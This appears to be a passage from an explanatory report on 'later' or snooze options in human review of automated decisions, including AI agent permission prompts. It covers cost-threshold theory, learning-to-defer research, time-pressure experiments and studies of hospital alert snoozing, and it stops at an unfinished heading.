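# Deferral options in human review of automated decisions

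## What a deferral option is and when it is worth using

A deferral option lets a person reviewing an automated system's proposal postpone the decision instead of approving or denying it. In the simplest case, the reviewer has one proposal and three buttons: "approve", "deny" and "later". Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's shared drive and asks permission to delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year. Pressing "later" makes sense if a colleague who knows what the folder holds gets back at two o'clock, but much less sense if the reviewer just wants to avoid thinking about the decision.

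A deferral option gives a reviewer a third choice besides accepting or rejecting, and may be labeled snooze, shelve, standby, pend or defer. It appears in hospital software, control rooms, cockpits and insurance offices, and more recently in permission prompts, where AI agents ask a person for approval before acting. Few studies test the option itself. The theory of when to use it is older and better developed than the evidence, and much of it comes from work on machines that read printed characters and sometimes leave one unclassified.

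### What "later" leaves open

What a "later" button does depends on who holds the item after a reviewer presses it, what brings it back, what happens in the meantime, and what the system does if nobody ever answers, and two products can differ on all four.

An item is pending from the moment the reviewer sees it until it has a final answer. Its return condition is whatever brings it back, which can be a set time, an event, new information or another person. A 2010 specification from the standards body OASIS, for software that routes tasks to people, has two pause commands. One suspends a task until someone resumes it, which is riskier because somebody has to remember to do so. The other requires the user to specify how long the pause lasts or when it ends. A resumed task returns to its previous state, so a task that an employee had already claimed goes back to that employee rather than to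 the common pool.

What happens to a case while it waits for review can matter more than the reviewer's eventual decision. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social platform whose software decides both whether each new post stays up and whether it joins the queue for human review. Every waiting post is therefore already subject to a provisional decision. If a harmful post stays up for three days pending review, the platform has in effect approved it for that time. Since most people see a post soon after it appears, removing it on day four may do very little good.

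The last setting is the timeout default, which is what the system does with a pending item when its time runs out. It can approve, deny, ask again or pass the item on. IBM's product documentation page *State transition diagrams for to-do tasks* describes software that passes on, or escalates, a task that nobody claims or completes in time, whereas a user has to suspend a task by hand. A system with no timeout also has a default, though nobody may have chosen it. Without a timeout, the unanswered folder stays on the drive forever, which is in effect a denial, while the unanswered post stays online and is in effect approved.

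### Answers that look similar

A deferral option lets a user set an alert aside temporarily. A doctor can snooze an alert for a set period, after which it can appear again, and a control-room operator can shelve an alarm, which takes it off the main list with a record and a time limit. Overriding an alert, by contrast, closes the matter, because the user dismisses it without doing what it advises. The difference is clearest at a hard stop, an alert that the user must answer before continuing to work. Without a "later" button, a user who doesn't yet know the answer has to give one anyway.

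Escalation changes who decides. OASIS also separates escalation from pausing, with one command that forwards a task to another part of the organization and another that assigns it to a named user. A reviewer who asks a colleague what is in the folder, and then answers the agent personally, has deferred rather than escalated. Escalating would mean sending the colleague the whole request and having no further part in it.

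"Cannot tell" can also be a final answer. A fingerprint examiner who reports an inconclusive result has finished the comparison, and the prints are compared again only if someone orders it.

Deferral options are most likely to be confused with learning to defer, a line of machine-learning research in which the machine defers. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes the original formulation, by Madras and colleagues in 2018, as a choice in each case between having the model predict and having a human expert decide. In related research, a model can abstain without involving anyone. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that these literatures differ in what happens after the model abstains. In learning to defer, the case usually goes to a human whose performance the researchers model explicitly, while in ranking and recommendation systems it may go to other software.

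In learning to defer, a model passes some cases to a human, who makes the final decision. A deferral option lets the human postpone that decision. The theory has a gap when both happen in the same case. Lykouris and Weng assume that a human reviewer observes the true harm of a post. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that pass uncertain questions to experts, assumes that the experts always answer correctly. Neither model includes an expert who reviews a case and then postpones the decision.

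*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how people judge cases that a model defers to them. The task was to say whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. The model was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The software deferred to a human when the model's score fell between two thresholds, which happened for about 1% of images. Participants judged 80 of these deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions, which were no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. They did markedly better when they were told that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. The benefit of hiding the prediction is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on about half of them. The benefit of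 disclosing the deferral is more relevant to deferral options. It suggests that reviewers might look more closely at a returning item labelled "put off earlier", but this is a guess, because nobody in the experiment postponed anything.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is harmful. Suppose that approving a harmful action costs 100, denying a harmless one costs 10, and correct answers cost nothing. Deferring costs 4, for the delay and the second look, and for now assume that it always leads to the right answer. The expected costs are:

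- approve: 100*p*
- deny: 10(1 − *p*)
- defer: 4

Approving has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* is below 4, which means *p* is under 0.04. Denying has the lowest expected loss when 10(1 − *p*) is below 4, which means *p* is over 0.6. The reviewer should defer when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.6.

Without the third button, there is a single threshold at *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09, where 100*p* equals 10(1 − *p*). The reviewer approves below it and denies above it. Doubt is greatest at this threshold, where either answer costs about 9.1 on average, so if deferring costs more than that, it is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the same condition for machines: if rejecting a case costs too much, always making a prediction costs less.

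In general, if a wrong approval costs *A*, a wrong denial costs *D* and deferring costs *c*, the reviewer should defer when *p* is between *c*/*A* and 1 − *c*/*D*. This range exists only if *c* is less than *AD*/(*A* + *D*).

The rule derives from the engineer C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, in two papers that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In the second and more often cited paper, from 1970, the machine withholds its decision when even the likeliest character is not likely enough, and sends the pattern for "rescan or manual inspection". The threshold depends on the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error, and every error has the same loss. That doesn't suit the folder, where one mistake is ten times as bad as the other. Chow's first paper, from 1957, gives each kind of mistake its own loss, because misreading a four as an asterisk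 may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The machine then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, with rejection as one of the choices.

When the two possible errors are equally bad, the rule becomes symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the classifier rejects whenever the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, every probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, so the classifier doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. Similarly, a human reviewer only has to place the proposal in one of three bands.

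It may still be hard to judge whether a case falls within the range where deferring is best. In the folder example the lower edge of that range is 4%, and it is not obvious that anyone can tell a 3% risk from a 10% one by looking at a prompt. A reviewer who mistakes a 10% risk for a 3% one will approve at an expected cost of 10, when deferring would have cost 4. Machines face the same problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that Fumera and colleagues later found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are well off.

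Correct deferral will also usually look like a waste of time. Chow noted in 1970 that rejecting withholds some answers that would have been correct, along with the errors. If twenty proposals each have a 5% chance of harm, approving all of them leads to an average loss of 100, because one is expected to be harmful. Deferring all of them leads to a loss of 80, so the reviewer is right to defer, even though on average nineteen of the delays will turn out to have been unnecessary.

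### When waiting teaches nothing

All of this assumed that deferral ends in the right answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer presses "later", learns nothing and never comes back. If the timeout default is approval, the expected loss is 4 + 100*p*, which is 4 more than approving at once, whatever *p* is. If the default is denial, the expected loss is 4 + 10(1 − *p*), again 4 more than denying at once. If the system instead asks again and the reviewer knows no more than before, each deferral adds 4 and leads back to the same choice.

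| Chance of harm | Approve now | Deny now | Defer, right answer follows | Defer, nothing learned, automatic approval | Defer, nothing learned, automatic denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 34 | 11 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 3 | 4 | 74 | 7 |

In the last column, where the chance of harm is 30%, letting the request lapse into denial has an expected loss of 11, compared with 30 for approving it. Empty deferral is therefore an improvement for someone who would otherwise have clicked "approve" without reading, though clicking "deny" would be better still.

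In most real cases, deferring provides some information but not certainty, and medicine has a well-developed analysis of this situation. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat, or order a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test and follow the result between them. The choice has the same structure as in the folder example, but the test can be wrong and may harm the patient, so both thresholds depend on its reliability and risks.

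Information is therefore worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A text from the National Academies Press illustrates this with an exercise test for a patient who very probably has the disease. An abnormal result puts the probability at 0.98 and a normal one at 0.76. Many physicians would consider that difference too small to make the test worthwhile for diagnosis, and if they would treat at 0.76 anyway, the result cannot change what they do. In the folder example, the dividing line is 9%. If the reviewer puts the risk at 50%, and the colleague's vague recollection could only move it to 30% or 70%, the answer is "deny" either way and there is no reason to wait until two o'clock.

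The timeout default matters a good deal when deferral works only some of the time. Suppose half of all deferred items, harmful and harmless alike, get the right answer and the other half time out. With automatic approval, the range in which deferring is the best choice shrinks from 4–60% to 8–10%. With automatic denial, the range is about 9–20%. If fewer than about 44% of deferred items get a proper answer, deferral is never the best choice under either default. These figures depend on the example's costs.

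### The queue

So far we have assumed that each deferral has a fixed cost of 4. In practice the cost depends on how many items are already waiting, because a person has to review each one. According to Lykouris and Weng, Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on estimated harm and send every post between them to a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore how many posts are arriving and how many reviewers are working, so busy periods bring long delays, and in quiet periods reviewers sit idle while the software makes avoidable mistakes. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from trusting the software exceeds an estimate of the added delay, which is based on the number of similar posts already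 waiting. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion.

Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the cost rule. In their model, the cost of a deferral is the expert's review plus the expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue, and the best threshold changes with the backlog. In a test on medical exam questions, an algorithm that accounted for the queue had no advantage over one that did not, as long as the experts kept pace. When they fell behind, deferred questions piled up and accounting for the queue became essential.

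Their formula for clearing a backlog shows how a queue raises the cost of deferring. Suppose each waiting item costs 0.5 an hour, the reviewer finishes one item an hour and nothing new arrives. Deferring the first item in the queue then costs an extra 0.5, the second an extra 1 and the third an extra 1.5. Deferring the eighth costs 8 instead of 4, and the range in which deferring is the best choice narrows from 4–60% to 8–20%. By the eleventh, the cost has passed the limit of 9.1, and the reviewer should decide instead of deferring. If new items keep arriving, they wait behind the old ones and the cost reaches that limit sooner.

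In these models, machines send work to people. A reviewer who defers an item to themselves has an extra problem, because they have to read it again. Suppose a reviewer can look at 60 items an hour and receives 45 new ones. If they defer on a quarter of all looks, each item needs 1.33 looks on average, and the reviewer only just keeps up. If they defer on a third, the work comes to 67.5 looks an hour and the backlog grows. Eventually, either items will probably time out and get the default decision, or the reviewer will look at each one less carefully.

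Weighing each item separately leaves out one benefit of deferral, which is learning how reliable the system is. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, nobody checks the answers that the system accepts, so only deferred cases provide evidence of the language model's reliability. Their algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of reliability and defers more while it has little evidence. A team might reasonably do the same during a new AI agent's first few weeks, provided that someone investigates the deferred requests.

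Alert fatigue, the decline in people's attention to alerts or prompts as the number of them grows, by contrast weakens the case for deferral. Most models of deferral leave it out and treat human performance as constant throughout the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets human performance vary with the workload so far, and sets lower and upper limits on how much work the machine may hand over. It models fatigue from work in general, not from alerts in particular, but the effect on a deferral option is probably similar. Every press of "later" produces at least one more prompt. If the reviewer is paying less attention by the time that prompt appears, waiting is less likely to lead to the right answer, so it is worth the 4 in fewer cases.

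## How time pressure affects the choice to put off a decision

Most of the evidence suggests that people put off decisions less often under time pressure. This may be because hurried people consider fewer things, and someone who considers only one thing about a proposal rarely feels torn. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people making shopping choices or imagining everyday ones, and two timed studies of people working with AI advice gave them no option to defer. Reviewers with many requests and little time might instead defer more often, because it is a quick way to get an item off the screen.

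### Why hurry could work either way

The first prediction fits a model from Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*. In their model, a person gathers evidence until one option has enough support, but defers if a separate inner time limit runs out first. The limit may be deliberate, or it may just be the moment the person gets distracted. Hard choices take longer, so people defer them more often. If hurry makes people impatient, the limit gets shorter and they should defer more.

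But time pressure can also reduce how much evidence people want before they answer. Suppose four requests would take a reviewer 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds to settle, and the reviewer defers any request not settled within 35 seconds. They defer one. If time pressure only cuts their patience to 15 seconds, they defer three. If it instead halves the evidence they want, the requests take 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds and they defer none. If it halves both, they defer one, as before. In this model, time pressure can therefore lead to more or fewer deferrals, depending on whether patience or the evidence wanted falls faster.

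Dhar and Nowlis (1999), in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, argued for the second prediction and tested it in five studies. In their account, a shopper first picks a favourite and then decides whether to buy it or wait. Picking a favourite is hard when each product is better in some way, which psychologists call conflict. Time pressure pushes shoppers towards rules that avoid trade-offs, such as taking the cheapest, and makes them concentrate on the features that differ between products. Both effects make it easier to pick a favourite, so shoppers have less reason to wait.

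The results fitted this account. Time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. It also reduced deferral when the products had the same faults but different strengths, as with two cameras that share a poor battery, where one has a better lens and the other a better screen. It did not reduce deferral when the products had the same strengths but different faults, as with two cameras that share an excellent lens, where one is too heavy and the other too slow. This is presumably because concentrating on the differences then means concentrating on the faults.

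One reason to be careful with this result is that it depends on conflict making people defer, and that link now looks weak. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) went back over published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that a robust link between conflict and deferral has yet to be shown. They studied conflict, not time pressure, and a direct replication of the 1999 result is hard to find. Still, if conflict doesn't reliably make people defer, it is less clear what time pressure was removing.

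The people in these studies also may not have been postponing their decisions. Mitomii (2016), in *Time Pressure and a "Decision of Deferral"?*, questioned whether the 1999 experiments could measure postponement. Consumer studies often have a single "no choice" answer that covers both "I'll decide later" and "I don't want either of these", whereas a reviewer has a separate button for each.

### When "decide later" and "neither" are separate answers

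Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, separated the two. They gave 312 people, mostly German students, eight versions of an everyday decision, such as choosing between two seminars or two apartments. Participants could pick either option, decide at a later time, or refuse both. In half of the versions the deadline was close (tomorrow, or in a week for the bigger decisions) and in the other half it was a month or two away. Averaged over all the versions, the answers were:

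| Answer | Distant deadline | Near deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one of the two options | 56% | 81% |
| Decide later | 24% | 2% |
| Refused both | 20% | 17% |

Deferral almost disappeared when the deadline was near. The share of people who picked an option rose by almost the same amount, and refusals hardly changed. The same thing happened when both options were unattractive, with the share of people who took one anyway rising from 37% to 64%. If reviewers behave the same way, taking away their time to defer would mostly produce approvals, including approvals of things they don't much like. It is very uncertain whether they would, because a student who refuses both apartments has nowhere to live, while denying an AI agent's request to delete a folder does very little harm.

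The time pressure in Berens and Funke's study came from an offer that would soon expire, and the students had as long as they liked to answer the survey. Deferring an enrolment that closes tomorrow gains little and risks losing the place, so it is also better not to defer under the cost rule. A reviewer with forty requests and no deadlines is short of their own time, but each request can wait, so we can learn little about that reviewer from Berens and Funke's result.

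Participants were less satisfied with their own behaviour after deferring (55 out of 100) than after picking an option (70) or refusing both (73). More indecisive people deferred somewhat more often, but the deadline affected deferral far more than personality did.

### Does a "later" button save time?

A hurried reviewer will also care how long it takes to use the deferral button. Two experiments had opposite results on this, and neither set a time limit.

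Bhatia and Mullett showed 58 people 100 pairs of films, once with a forced choice and once with an extra key for deferring when they couldn't decide. People deferred on 23% of the pairs. An average decision took 2.01 seconds without the key and 1.56 seconds with it, counting the deferrals. When forced to choose, people took longer on the pairs they deferred in the other condition (2.58 seconds) than on the rest (1.87 seconds).

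The defer key saved time, but only because people didn't have to return to the pairs they deferred. If every deferred pair came back and took 2.58 seconds the second time, the average would be 1.56 + 0.23 × 2.58, or about 2.15 seconds, which is slightly slower than making people choose in the first place. For the key to save time overall, the second look has to take less than 2.58 seconds, perhaps because useful information has become available in the meantime.

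Xu, Jin and Lauwereyns (2023), in *The framing of choice nudges prolonged processing*, used a task that looks more like review, because items appeared one at a time. They asked 64 students to fill a virtual basket, with room for either five or fifteen items, from a series of 80 food pictures. Students could answer "take it" or "leave it", and in half of the tasks they could also answer "wait". When "wait" was available, students took longer overall and accepted a smaller share of the items. "Wait" was the slowest of the three answers when the basket held fifteen items, but it took about as long as "take it" when the basket held five.

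The food task also had a timeout default, which was denial. Once the basket was full, everything on "wait" was dropped, and those items came back only if a student reached the end of the series with room left. This may help explain why the two experiments disagree. The film instructions presented deferral as a way out for people who were stuck, whereas a food item on "wait" might still make it into the basket, so students had more to think about. This is only a guess, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

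Waiting sometimes brings new information. In *Deciding Not to Decide*, Gluth, Rieskamp and Büchel (2013) had people buy or reject fictitious stocks as information about them arrived piece by piece. They point out that someone in this position may decide to delay and stop weighing the evidence for a while, which standard models of decision time don't allow for. A reviewer who has pressed "later" may also have stopped thinking about the item, and would then have to start almost from scratch on the second look.

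### How far shopping resembles review

A shopper usually compares two products, while a reviewer usually has one proposal. Dhar and Nowlis's mechanism depends on the comparison. When they described the task purely as a decision about whether to defer, time pressure no longer drew attention away from the features that the options shared. Their result therefore probably applies better to someone choosing between two plans from an AI agent than to someone deciding whether the agent may delete a folder.

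Choosing a film or a snack also matters less than deciding on a serious request. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans report seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often, even when deferring cost them money. If that holds in general, experiments with films and snacks will understate how much people want to put off a serious request. Berens and Funke found no such link, but they only asked people to rate a decision's importance and did not vary it.

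The biggest difference between reviewers and shoppers is probably that reviewers see the machine's recommendation from the start, while shoppers normally choose without one. Agreeing with the recommendation clears the item as quickly as pressing "later" does, and the item doesn't come back.

### Hurry when the machine has already answered

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%.

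Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing it and could then revise, and some got a random mixture of the three. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half of them had two timers on the screen. One timer showed the total time left, and the other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned orange, then red, and continued into negative numbers, but there were no consequences for running over.

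Each pair of figures below gives the result without timers, then with timers. The accuracy score gives half marks for a second-best medicine. The last column shows overreliance, which is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
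| Answer first, then advice | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

When advice was on the screen from the start, people under time pressure worked almost twice as fast and lost little accuracy, but they followed 59% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 41% without time pressure. Accuracy fell little because only 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so the increase affected about 7 puzzles in 100, and following good recommendations gave people correct answers quickly. A reviewer's job is to catch flawed proposals, so how often people follow flawed recommendations matters more in review work than their average score. Current AI systems make far fewer mistakes than this one did, and the size of the effect may well be different with them.

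These people weren't running out of time either, since they averaged 41 seconds against a recommended 60. The timers therefore seem to have changed how they worked, not just cut them short. An earlier experiment with 159 people suggests the same. Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes and found that, after one timed block, people stayed fast even without timers. The researchers found no clear rise in overreliance, perhaps because the habit of working fast carried over into the untimed blocks.

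Other research is mixed. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that giving people more time made them less anchored to the AI's answer, but Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to revise a first answer usually relied on the AI less. Hurried people may favour whichever answer is already there, and if they have already given their own, keeping it may be the quickest thing to do.

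### Ten minutes per court case

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a task much closer to real approve-or-deny work. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and case files average about 55 pages.

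The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Both groups had a 10-minute countdown for each case, and each group produced 204 case evaluations. The students could answer only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". If time ran out, the website marked anything unfinished as "Satisfied" by default.

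On average, students with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often on each requirement and spent 12.8 fewer seconds on it, a saving of about a quarter. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some. Based on that saving, unaided students spent about 49 seconds on each of the seven requirements, or a little under six minutes per case, so the time limit was probably loose for most of them. Because both groups had the same limit, the study measures the effect of advice under a time limit but not the effect of the limit itself.

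When unanswered questions count as approvals once time runs out, and most proposals are fine, a reviewer can score well by doing nothing. This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. One requirement, concerning the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, was defective in 14 of the 204 evaluations. A student who always left that question blank would have been right 93% of the time while missing every defect. Unaided students, who read the files, scored 86%, and those with the assistant scored 95%.

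The real court may have a similar problem. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had not rejected any of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. Unaided students rejected 73% of the cases with defects that serious. The students had ten minutes instead of four, but they also had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone.

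Neither the students nor the people treating aliens could put an item off, so neither study tests the two predictions about deferral. The research assistants who prepared the answer key for the court cases had the closest thing to a third answer. They could mark a point "Unclear", which was a final answer rather than a deferral, and they did so 11 times in 8,400. They spent about 14 minutes per case and had detailed guidelines. With enough time and clear instructions, they apparently had very little use for the option. It is still unknown whether a staff attorney with four minutes would use a "later" button more often or would just approve the case.

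## Snooze buttons on hospital alerts

Clinicians often press snooze, and many never return to the alert. At the University of Iowa's hospital, they snoozed about two-thirds of alerts about preventing blood clots, and tripling the length of the snooze did not reduce the number of alerts. In a network of primary care clinics, doctors formally put off only 15% of alerts about blood pressure, but most of the reasons they gave for overriding alerts were also postponements. Both studies measured the use of an existing deferral option, so neither shows what would have happened without one. In the closest test of that, a hospital system in New York removed the "dismiss" button from a flu vaccine alert. Alerts then fell sharply, and vaccinations may have fallen slightly.

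### How an alert fires

Clinicians read patients' notes and order tests and drugs in software called an electronic health record. An alert is a rule in that software. When a clinician does something specific, such as opening or closing a patient's chart, the software checks the patient's data against the rule. If the data match and the alert is meant for that clinician, the alert fires, showing a recommendation and a set of possible answers. Researchers call such tools clinical decision support.

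Unlike an alarm clock, a snoozed hospital alert does not go off again as soon as the hour is up, because a clinician's own action triggers it. After the hour, it can fire again only when that clinician next uses the patient's chart. If the clinician never does, the alert never comes back to them.

Some alerts appear at the edge of the screen, while others interrupt the clinician's work. The strictest kind is the hard stop, which requires a response, though not necessarily the recommended one. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study with 12 clinicians, many found the interruptive alerts annoying and asked to be able to defer them. But many also said that they overlooked the noninterruptive alerts, or put them off and forgot about them. A snooze button on a hard stop is meant to address both complaints by letting the clinician continue working and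 then interrupting again later.

### The blood clot alert at Iowa

Doctors often give hospital patients drugs such as heparin to prevent blood clots in their veins. Hentzen, Hacker and colleagues (2022), in *Seeking the Right Time for Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Alerts*, studied an alert about this treatment at an 800-bed hospital in Iowa. It fired when a clinician tried to close the chart of an adult inpatient who had at least one risk factor for clots and no order for preventive treatment. The chart stayed open until the clinician ordered treatment, recorded that it was not indicated, or snoozed the alert. Snoozing left the patient without treatment unless somebody ordered it later, so while the alert was pending, the effect was the same as a denial.

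This one alert made up 13% of all alerts at the hospital, and fewer than 5% of the answers to it changed a patient's care. But it also led directly to 20% of the hospital's orders for preventive treatment, which was a good reason to keep it on. The hospital had added the snooze button in an earlier project, for emergencies and for clinicians who didn't yet know enough to answer. It expected clinicians to use the button rarely, but they chose it 67% of the time.

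The software originally allowed only a one-hour snooze. When an update made longer ones possible, Hentzen and colleagues aimed to cut the number of alerts by 25%. They collected data for nine weeks with the one-hour snooze, then set it to two hours for five weeks and three hours for seven. They planned to go back to one hour if treatment rates or scores on standard quality measures fell significantly.

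| | 1-hour snooze | 2-hour snooze | 3-hour snooze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of data | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Alerts per 100 admissions | 168 | 179 | 176 |
| Alerts snoozed | 67.0% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Patients given preventive drugs | 50.9% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Score on quality measures | 86.0% | 86.9% | 88.0% |

The number of alerts didn't fall, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. Clinicians snoozed slightly less often when the snooze lasted three hours. The quality score rose by a statistically significant two points, but it is hard to see why a longer snooze would have caused that.

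The flat treatment rate is mildly reassuring for a hospital that wants to allow longer snoozes. However, it measures only whether patients received a drug, not how quickly, and the researchers didn't report how many developed clots. The three periods also came one after another, so another change at the hospital could have hidden an effect.

### Why longer snoozes did not reduce alerts

If every snoozed alert returned to the same clinician, who snoozed it 67% of the time at each showing, the clinician would see each alert about three times on average (1/(1 − 0.67)) before settling it. By this simple estimate, about two-thirds of all alerts would be repeats.

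Only 32% of alerts in the first nine weeks were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient, an average of about 1.5 showings (1/(1 − 0.32)) for each pairing of clinician and patient. At most 48% of the snoozes (0.32/0.67) can have led to a repeat. In the other cases, somebody else may have ordered the treatment, the patient may have gone home, or the clinician may never have used that chart again.

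A longer snooze can prevent only repeats that would have come before it ended. With the one-hour snooze, the median gap between repeats was already 3.4 hours, so more than half of them would have come too late for a three-hour snooze to prevent. The rest made up less than 16% of all alerts, so preventing every one of them would still have missed the 25% target, and some were presumably only delayed. To reach the target by preventing repeats alone, the snooze would have had to eliminate 78% of them.

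The software worked as intended. With the three-hour snooze, hardly any repeats came within three hours, and the median gap rose to 8.3 hours. Repeats fell from 32% to 28% of alerts, or from about 54 to about 49 per 100 admissions. But alerts that were not repeats rose from about 114 to about 127 per 100 admissions, more than offsetting the drop in repeats. That rise may be due to chance. Or longer snoozes may have left some patients without an order for longer, so that more of their other clinicians saw the alert, but this is speculation.

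The number of recipients seems to have mattered more than the length of the snooze. On average, four clinicians received the alert about each patient, and a snooze applied only to the clinician who pressed it, so the others still got theirs. If the average of four covers only patients who set off the alert, roughly 29 of every 100 admissions did so, and each of those admissions had about six alerts.

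Many clinicians snoozed the alert once and never saw it again, and clinicians who snoozed only once accounted for a third of all responses. Hentzen and colleagues suggest that some of them were not on the patient's main team. A specialist who opens a chart to check one result has good reason to leave clot prevention to the doctors in charge, but the alert had no button for "not my patient". Snooze was the closest option, and using it left the decision to whoever opened the chart next, though nobody was notified.

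At the other extreme, 10 of the 661 clinicians who used the snooze button made 17% of the snoozes (1,502 of 8,686) during the seven weeks when a snooze lasted three hours. They averaged about 150 each, compared with 11 for the other users. Eight were hospitalists, doctors who specialize in caring for inpatients, so they were probably the right people to alert. Five of the ten snoozed more than 90% of their alerts, and four never placed an order through the alert, so they seem to have used the button mainly to close the chart.

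Hentzen and colleagues conclude that the hospital needs to change how clinicians think about the alert, starting by talking to these ten clinicians. This seems sensible, although their snoozes were only about 11% of all alerts in that period. An order stops the alert for everyone, so persuading the ten to answer could also prevent repeats for other clinicians. The records don't show whether any particular snooze was justified, and some of the ten may have had clinical reasons for waiting.

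### Fewer recipients, or no "dismiss" button

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested sending a similar alert to fewer people. Clinicians were overriding its blood clot alert more than 90% of the time, according to its *Program to safely reduce VTE prophylaxis best practice alert (BPA) firings* (2024). The hospital randomly assigned patients to the old alert, which fired for every staff member who opened the chart, or to a new one, which fired only for the patient's first-contact clinician and the attending physician, who has overall responsibility.

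The new version reduced alerts by about 43%, from 1.4 to 0.8 per hospital stay. In both groups, 81% of patients received timely treatment. Clots occurred 13 times with the old version and 9 times with the new one, too few to show a difference. Snooze length did not contribute to the reduction in alerts, which was much larger than the one Iowa had hoped to get from longer snoozes. The two hospitals and their alerts differ, but the result fits the idea that Iowa was asking too many people.

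*Optimizing Provider Decision-Making with Clinical Decision Support Tools and Behavioral Nudges* (Lu, Tsuruo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test of forcing a decision. NYU Langone's flu vaccine alert originally fired about 23 times per patient per day, and clinicians dismissed it more than 99% of the time. Dismissing the alert closed it without a decision, and it kept coming back, so the button worked like a snooze with no set length. The hospital replaced the button with a choice between "order" and "do not order".

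Over a two-month trial, alerts fell from 23.5 to 8.4 per patient per day, and vaccination compliance at discharge fell from 90.8% to 87.7%. Whether the reduction in alerts justified the drop in compliance depends on how much harm the interruptions were doing, which is difficult to measure.

It is unclear how much of the fall in alerts came from removing the button. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, which summarizes the same project, reports that alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, but that the hospital also suppressed the alert in areas where staff carry out procedures. It also reports no loss of vaccination orders, which is hard to reconcile with the lower compliance in the other account. Still, forcing an answer would plausibly help more here than changing the snooze did at Iowa. At 23 alerts per patient per day, a large share were probably repeats, whereas two-thirds of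 Iowa's alerts were not.

In another test, NYU Langone itself chose when the alert would return. The standard flu alert fired whenever staff opened a certain part of the chart. A new version fired once after admission and again only after someone ordered the patient's discharge. Total alerts fell from 5.8 to 1.6 per patient, and the vaccination rate fell from 11.0% to 8.9%. Lu and colleagues decided that four extra alerts per patient were not worth a gain of two percentage points. A flu vaccine can usually wait until the end of a hospital stay, so a fixed return makes sense. The same schedule would be dangerous for clot prevention, because the patient needs protection during the stay.

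NYU Langone runs such tests as quick randomized trials inside the record software. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail. A hospital could use it to compare snooze lengths, or an alert with and without a snooze button, over the same weeks, which would avoid the main weakness of the Iowa study.

### When the alert comes back after ten minutes

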